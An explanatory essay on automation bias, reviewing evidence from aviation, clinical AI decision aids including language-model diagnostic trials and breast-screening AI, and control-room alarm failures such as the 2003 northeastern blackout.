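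Flight 214 is limited evidence about trust. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to a combination of expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and nobody can rerun the approach with rested pilots or without an autothrottle to see which of these mattered. The pilots described what they had believed after the crash, and the phantom memories in the 1998 experiment are a reason to treat such accounts with caution. We also don't know how many other 777 crews had entered HOLD on approach, noticed the falling speed and landed normally. The accident does show that a trained crew can overlook a failing approach for long enough to crash, even with the airspeed displayed throughout. The simulator studies are better evidence of how often such lapses happen and whether automation causes them.

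### What happens to manual skill

A pilot who notices that the automation is wrong still has to be able to fly the aircraft manually. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB urged the airline in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to let its pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights.

In a 2014 study, NASA research psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills pilots need to practise. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their flying and asked what they had been thinking about. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they reported seldom practising. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument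 had failed. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) summarised the finding as a loss of the critical thinking that lets pilots adapt to unexpected situations.

Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues took this to mean that pilots can keep these skills by actively following the flight while the automation flies it. But pilots who find it harder to follow a flight may also be more likely to let their minds wander. The study tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how good they used to be.

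If the mental skills are the ones that fade, the loss affects more than emergencies. To see that an automated system is wrong, a pilot needs an independent idea of where the aircraft should be and what it should do next. In the formula for when a check is worth making, fading skill lowers d, the chance that the check catches an error. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, failures have to be twice as common to justify the same check. A pilot who has lost the skill to check therefore has less reason to check and gets less practice at it. No experiment has followed pilots for long enough to measure how strong this cycle is.

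### Harm and benefit

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, concluded that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. He also said, "Automation has made aviation safer", according to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics. The experiments are consistent with both statements. The students tested by Skitka, the pilots tested by Sarter and Schroeder, and the controllers tested by Metzger and Parasuraman all did better with a working aid than with no aid.

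Researchers build failures into these experiments, so the error rates apply only to the moments when automation fails. Suppose the icing aid gave wrong advice once in 1,000 encounters, and pilots still stalled in 89% of the encounters where it was wrong. They would stall in 18.1% of all encounters, compared with 30% without the aid, and wrong advice would account for only one stall in 200. An aid this reliable is worth having even if nobody catches its mistakes, unless its errors are much more destructive than the ones it prevents or one flaw affects many aircraft at once.

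Accident reports give a more pessimistic picture because they include the accidents that automation contributed to but not the ones it prevented. Suppose automation prevents 80 out of 100 accidents and causes five new ones. The total falls from 100 to 25, but automation now plays a part in a fifth of them, where before it played none. As automation prevents more of the old kinds of accident, its share of the remaining ones grows.

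It is hard to say how much of aviation's improved safety record is due to automation. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training all improved over the same decades, and no airline operates a fleet without autopilots for comparison.

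## What happens when clinicians get wrong advice from software?

Clinicians use software to read scans, suggest diagnoses and warn about prescriptions, and hospitals usually rely on a person to make the final decision and catch the software's errors. In experiments, clinicians often miss these errors and sometimes do worse than they would have done without the software. Unlike aviation, medicine also has evidence from a randomized trial, which assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI.

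A decision aid can lead a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one. It can also leave a clinician's own mistake uncorrected, either because the aid is wrong too or because the clinician rejects its correct advice. Over months or years, using the aid may weaken the skills clinicians need when they work without it.

### Unmarked cancers and the 26% figure

In an early study from 2004, Alberdi and colleagues examined computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers detected it 21% of the time, compared with 46% without the software. These misses were omission errors, and readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. The cancers were also hard to see, since readers missed more than half of them even without the software.

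US clinics widely adopted this software anyway. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane partly blames the way radiologists read alongside the software, which fits Alberdi's result.

In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research on automation bias and estimated that people given wrong advice are 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people given no advice. (In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) credit the figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera.) The increase is relative, so if unaided clinicians are wrong 30% of the time, wrong advice would make them wrong about 38% of the time.

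A ratio like this depends heavily on how hard the cases are. In Alberdi's study, misses rose from 54% to 79%, a relative increase of 46%. Skitka's students overlooked 3% of events without an aid and 41% of those their aid missed, a relative increase of more than 1,200%. The absolute increases, 25 and 38 percentage points, are much closer.

The 26% figure also doesn't show how often clinicians follow wrong advice. In an older study cited in *Black Box Warning*, software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

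### How much experience helps

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists thought that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

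| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestion was right, since anyone could get the answer by accepting it. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of them wrong.

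The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes how much right advice helped the radiologists. It would be fairer to compare them with the same radiologists working alone. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful when there are real consequences, though they might also be less careful with a more accurate system.

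Doctors were more resilient in a larger study, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The doctors' accuracy held steady, although they deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

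Doctors can be misled by wrong advice from people as well as from software. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

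A recent study with commercial software produced a result much like Alberdi's. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with AI. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, so it missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

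With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when working alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as advising vendors to focus on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms. That doesn't explain why a false alarm would make readers more accurate. They may have recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, when they had the AI, which would lower the share of cancers caught and raise the share of normal cases cleared. Because everyone read without the AI first, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the second round.

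Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking explains the missed cancers, because readers fixated less often on these cases with the AI. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, while sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and not recognised it. Looking less isn't necessarily harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers examined 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They looked at less of the breast with AI, but distinguished cancers from normal cases better on average.

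Rosbach and colleagues looked for harmful changes of mind among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was a working system, but it was very accurate on only about half of the images. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

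In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert whose estimate had been on the right side of the threshold without AI followed its advice to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been on the wrong side followed it to the right one. The AI therefore seems to have caused more such errors than it corrected, even though it reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

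The 7% figure understates how readily experts followed bad advice, because they had no opportunity to do so in most of the 560 assessments, where either the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, say, the expert was right and the AI wrong in a quarter of the assessments, the 38 changes would mean that experts gave in 27% of the time. But some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image by eye twice will sometimes reach estimates on different sides of a cutoff without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

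The experts also showed anchoring, meaning that their estimates shifted toward a number they had seen. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, experts' final estimates reflected a weight of 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. An expert who started at 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%, on the other side of the cutoff. Giving two opinions similar weight is sensible if they are about equally good, so these weights alone don't show a bias. The better evidence is that poor AI estimates still influenced experts, though less strongly.

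Participants gave the AI's advice more weight under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown (0.48, up from 0.41). There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues argue that these errors became more severe under time pressure, because the estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases and such variable errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

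### Deliberately wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

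The scores average all six cases, including three without inserted errors, so they understate the errors' effect. If the doctors did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with good advice. It had no control group without access to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Sánchez points out that it also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

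A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted errors into three of six recommendations. All 72 doctors received the errors, but the half who also saw a warning cue scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This suggests that the wrong advice still misled some of the doctors who saw no cue, although the cue may have helped in other ways.

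### Wrong answers left uncorrected

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access evidently left many of their own errors uncorrected. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation.

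Sánchez calls this the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but related trials have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that the doctors using GPT-4 took longer, and describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

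In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the doctors saw the choice made by CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, left another 105 wrong, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

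Uncorrected errors were therefore more than four times as common as new ones. In 61 of the 105 cases, the doctor did not accept CORA's right answer, while in the other 44 CORA was wrong too. Only 17 doctors' answers went from right to wrong after CORA gave a wrong one. (The other six harmful changes are odd, because CORA had agreed with the doctor's right answer.) Underreliance did more damage than overreliance in this study. Doctors who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right 87.5% of the time, although they could not have known that at the time.

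### Better on average, worse when the software is wrong

Chanda and colleagues warn that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch. Their published counts are detailed enough to show how this happened with CORA:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
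| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so the gain in the first row easily outweighs the loss in the second, and the bottom row shows an overall improvement. But the doctors were supposed to catch CORA's errors, and after seeing its answer they caught only about a third of them, when they would have caught half on their own.

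The doctors' remaining errors also overlapped more with CORA's. CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions the doctors got wrong before seeing its answers, and on 48% of those they got wrong afterwards. Checking the doctors' answers against CORA's could therefore have exposed 80% of their original errors but only about half of their final ones.

CORA's citations may have contributed to the problem. When CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer, the doctor abandoned that answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. However, the doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have rated them more generously. Other kinds of supporting evidence haven't reliably protected clinicians either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues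 in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. It also used exam-style questions, so no patient's care was at stake.

### The net effect in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI on real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half of the 105,934 women, AI estimated the risk of cancer, assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

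The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers are the best available sign of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer (82 compared with 93), but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so.

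Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity (the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. Screening trials calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might not have appeared until years later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

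AI was also associated with higher cancer detection in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell. Neither study was randomized, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.

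MASAI is compatible with Taib and colleagues' finding that readers miss more of the cancers that AI misses. If AI lowers detection of those cancers by 32 points, as in their experiment, and raises detection of the cancers it marks by ten points, it helps overall when it marks more than about 76% of all cancers. In Taib and colleagues' deliberately difficult set, the AI marked only 65%.

The Swedish trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so it tests the combined effect of both changes, not just how the AI's marks affect a reader. Some women in the AI group may well have had missed cancers that a radiologist would have caught without the software, but other women benefited enough that the group as a whole did at least about as well as the comparison group.

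### Loss of unaided skill

Pilots who spend their flights supervising automation may lose some of the mental skills of flying. The best-known evidence of a similar loss in medicine comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In late 2021, the centres began using AI that points out polyps during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

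Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies. According to HMP Global Learning Network, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that included the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the decline. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* gives the study period as September 2021 to March 2022. The season therefore changed along with the technology, and the patients and the doctors' workload during the pandemic may have changed too. Including centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped rule out these explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor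 of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to prompts might search less carefully on a day without them and return to normal within a week. Three months is too short to tell. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, finds reassuring signs that doctors learn from the software over time.

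A loss of this size could still be worth accepting. In an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that gains 14 points when it uses AI and loses six when it doesn't will find more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. This comparison is rough because the two studies started from different detection rates and most of the extra adenomas in the trial were small. The loss would fall on patients whose doctors have to work without the AI, for example when it breaks down.

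### Alerts that clinicians override

With medication alerts, clinicians more often fail by dismissing the software's warnings than by relying on it too much. Prescribing software warns of allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study. That range is 20 years old, and hospitals have changed their software since, so it is a poor guide to the rate in any particular hospital today.

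A doctor may override an alert because they already know about the interaction and have decided that the drug is worth the risk, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians are careless. A better test is whether they override useless alerts more often than important ones. If they dismiss 90% of both, they have probably stopped reading them. Rates of 95% for useless alerts and 10% for important ones would suggest that the doctors are careful but the software is badly designed. Clinicians can also err by trusting alerts too much. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors.

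Clinicians, like other operators, learn to ignore alerts because false alarms can greatly outnumber true ones when the condition is uncommon. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians cannot notice such a problem because they see alerts one patient at a time. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse who was reassured by the absence of an alert would have been making a more dangerous mistake than one who dismissed every alert.

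## What goes wrong in the control rooms of plants and power grids?

Control room operators rarely see the equipment they run. They monitor it on screens, and because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, they depend on alarms to know where to look. An alarm system can fail by staying silent during real trouble, or by sounding so often that operators stop responding or can't keep up.

### The silent alarms at FirstEnergy

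Shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days, and the estimated cost in the US ranges from $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at about 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm. New readings piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting accurate data, but no further alarms appeared on the operators' screens or in the printed log. FirstEnergy had no alarm to show that the alarm software had failed.

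The server running the alarm software failed at 2:41. Its backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed at 2:54. The IT staff got automatic pages about both failures. They restarted the main server at 3:08, saw that all the expected programs were running, and believed they had fixed the problem. They hadn't told the control room about the failures, and they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

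Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. People outside the control room noticed the effects and called.

| Time | Event or call | Response in FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, asks about a shared line that briefly shut off at 2:27 | The operators find no alarm and don't pursue it |
| 3:05 | The first line shuts off for good | None |
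| 3:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from its substation | An operator repeats that there were no alarms, so there is no problem |
| 3:32 | The second line shuts off | None |
| From 3:35 | Two power plants and a control center in Pennsylvania report disturbances | The operators suspect a fault, but on somebody else's system |
| 3:36 | MISO, which coordinates the regional grid, warns of an overload | The operators take no corrective action |
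| 3:41 | The third line, the one AEP had called about, shuts off for good | None |
| 3:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
| 3:45 | AEP calls about the third line | The operators recognise that its circuit breakers are open |
| 3:56 | PJM, which coordinates a neighbouring region, reports an overload on a fourth line | The operators can't confirm it and think AEP "must have lost some major stuff" |
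| 4:06 | The fourth line shuts off and the blackout begins to spread | |

For 88 minutes the operators took the silence to mean that nothing important had changed, and they used it as evidence against people who said otherwise. AEP's report came from its own equipment at the other end of the line, so it could have served as an independent check. FirstEnergy's control system also held the status of the breakers, but the operators didn't compare it with AEP's reports until AEP told them that the line had shut off for good.

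The operators' confidence also influenced people with better information. A minute after the 3:19 call, AEP dismissed its own fault recorder's data as a "fluke". MISO might have caught the problem, but its operators missed the alarms they received about FirstEnergy's lines, and its software for estimating the state of the grid produced no usable results until 3:41.

### How suspicious should silence be?

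A long silence from an alarm system can be a sign of trouble. If a control room normally gets six alarms an hour, arriving at random, only about one hour in 400 would pass without any. Real alarms come in bursts, so quiet hours would be more common, but an hour without alarms on a hot, busy afternoon would still be a good reason to test the system. People notice a new sound more easily than the absence of an old one. The paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room also kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that anybody noticed or reported it.

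The operators also received the warnings separately. One worked across the hall from the others, they kept individual handwritten logs, and they seldom passed on what callers had told them. Suppose an operator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the grid is in serious trouble, and each warning call is four times as likely if it is in trouble as if it isn't. One call raises the chance only to about 1 in 250, which is easy to dismiss, but five calls raise it to about one half. This assumes that the calls are independent, although one harmless disturbance could prompt several. Even so, the control room as a whole may have had strong evidence of trouble, even if what each operator had heard was fairly weak evidence.

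Recognising the problem sooner could have helped. In the task force's modelling, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have kept the fourth line from shutting off at 4:06. But the operators would have had to decide on this drastic step quickly. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and FirstEnergy had never been through a major disturbance.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation that set reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the causes to the decisions of the people and organisations involved and objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, and three lines would have failed that afternoon even with perfect alarms. The alarm failure explains why the operators didn't respond to these losses while there was still time, but it would be wrong to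 blame the blackout on operators trusting their alarms too much.

### A spacecraft with a faulty adviser

Nobody can reconstruct exactly which readings each operator at FirstEnergy looked at. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin tracked which readings operators check by using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid announces faults, diagnoses them and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer records every reading the operator opens.

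For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings an operator would need to verify the diagnosis. An operator's score was the share of those readings they opened before ordering the repair. This answered Moray and Inagaki's demand that researchers say how much checking is enough before they call anyone complacent. The standard is strict because operators get no credit for saving time when the aid is probably right.

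In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used AutoCAMS to test whether experiencing failures makes people more careful. They trained 23 engineering students and warned all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail. For about half, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. Of the 14 faults in the main session, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

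The first time the system missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned about misses overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were tiny, and these percentages probably represent eight people and two. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure in the main session as the second had from training.

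This is better evidence for a first-failure effect than the older monitoring experiments. Both groups faced the same fault at the same time, but only one had seen the aid miss a fault before. The trained group did no better on the second miss than on the first, so the second was probably not much easier to spot. At least in this experiment, warning people that the aid could fail was much less effective than letting them see it fail.

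### What experience of one failure doesn't teach

The same training did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Most students in both groups followed it, 74% overall. For the earlier diagnoses, students had opened an average of 60% of the necessary readings, whether or not the aid had missed faults in training. The training changed only how closely they watched while the aid was silent. Just before a fault, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

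An earlier experiment by Manzey's group found the reverse. When the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which function failed and adjust their trust in that one. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable and note that it contradicts Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one function spreads to others. This specificity also means that experience of one kind of failure gives little protection against another. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before August 14, but the company said it had never failed in this way.

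In a simulation, a diagnostic aid gave each student about 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. The students who caught the error had opened 89% of the necessary readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. Checking probably helped, though the students who understood the simulation best may also have been the most inclined to check. At 95% confidence, 20 correct diagnoses rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so the aid's record didn't justify skipping half the readings unless a wrong repair would do little harm.

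About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong. They may have looked at the readings without taking them in, as Parasuraman and Manzey suggest people can. But a click shows only that the reading was on the screen. These students had about a day of training, so some may have read the numbers correctly without realizing that they contradicted the aid. An experienced operator would be less likely to make that mistake, but could still fail to take in the reading.

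In another AutoCAMS study published in 2008, only five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the other study. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only about two dozen people in each study. Training can't explain all of it either. Half of these 24 participants had not met wrong diagnoses in training, and at a 74% rate, about nine of those 12 would have followed the wrong one. The wrong diagnosis may have been easier to recognise in one study than in the other, so neither figure is a general rate at which operators follow bad advice.

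### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

The aid in these experiments never gave a false alarm, but real alarm systems often do. When faults are rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is accurate.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of 10,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of fault-free checks. In a million checks, the alarm will detect 99 of the 100 faults and sound falsely about 10,000 times, so only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine.

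To make half of the alarms genuine, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Better detection wouldn't achieve this, since the alarm already catches nearly every fault. One way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but it would then miss more faults. Suppose the measurements behind the alarm follow bell curves of equal width, one for healthy equipment and one for faulty. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms a hundredfold would lower detection from 99% to about 82%. In a million checks, false alarms would drop from 10,000 to 100, but missed faults would rise from one to 18. A designer might well prefer the false alarms if each missed fault could destroy a plant.

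After enough false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring an alarm can be a mistake even when it is false 99 times out of 100. At that rate, if each response takes five minutes, operators spend about eight hours responding for every real fault they find. Responding is therefore worthwhile if ignoring a real fault would lose more than about eight hours of work, and many faults in a power station would cause far greater losses. But the operator spends those five minutes on every alarm and may go years without seeing the benefit. The alarm may also interrupt more urgent work, in which case the potential loss would have to be larger to justify responding.

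In this example, silence is much more informative than an alarm. When the alarm is working and quiet, the chance of a fault is about one in a million, a hundredth of what it was before the check. On most days, FirstEnergy's operators would have been right to find silence reassuring. But once the software had stalled, the alarms would have been silent whatever happened to the grid, so their silence was no evidence that the grid was free of faults.

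### Misses and false alarms change different habits

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, proposed treating the response to an alarm (compliance) and the response to silence (reliance) as separate habits. False alarms should reduce compliance by making alarms less credible, and misses should reduce reliance by making silence less credible. In principle, a person could respond to every alarm and still keep watching the gauges when none is sounding.

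Stephen Dixon and Wickens tested the idea with people who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, as expected if people were slow to act on the alarms. Misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, probably because people who couldn't rely on the aid to alert them spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

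An eye-tracking study supports that explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared pilots who had no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two aids that were right 60% of the time. One tended to give false alarms and the other to miss failures. Where the pilots looked was consistent with Meyer's distinction.

Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, misses mainly affected reliance and false alarms mainly affected compliance, but each also affected the other habit to a smaller extent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek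 and Günzler studied the same question by examining how people respond to the credibility of alerts and of silence.

False alarms make people trust silence less, which is a mistake if the false alarms come from a low threshold. A low threshold makes the alarm very sensitive, so a fault during silence is less likely. In the example above, the chance of one is about one in a million with the low threshold and roughly 1 in 55,000 with the high one. But operators usually don't know where the designer set the threshold. Frequent false alarms could also come from a poor sensor, which would miss more faults too, so doubting the whole system is a reasonable guess. False alarms are also harder to overlook than misses, because everyone in the room hears the alarm.

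Aids that are right only 60% of the time are a poor guide to plants, where faults may be thousands of times rarer. Almost all the errors made by the alarm in the example are false alarms, so operators would get plenty of practice in doubting alarms but hardly any in doubting silence. If these habits are mostly separate, the same operator could ignore a genuine alarm one day and fail to notice a dead alarm system the next.

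### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. The closed valve trapped liquid in a distillation column, which raised the pressure. The excess went to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. Years earlier, the refinery had switched from a fast automatic pump for emptying the flare drum to a slower recycling arrangement. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the pipe leaving the drum was not designed to carry liquid and gas together, and corrosion had weakened it.

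During the emergency, the operators received more alarms than they could handle, and the important ones did not stand out. An overview of the process would have helped them find the cause, but their displays did not have one. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

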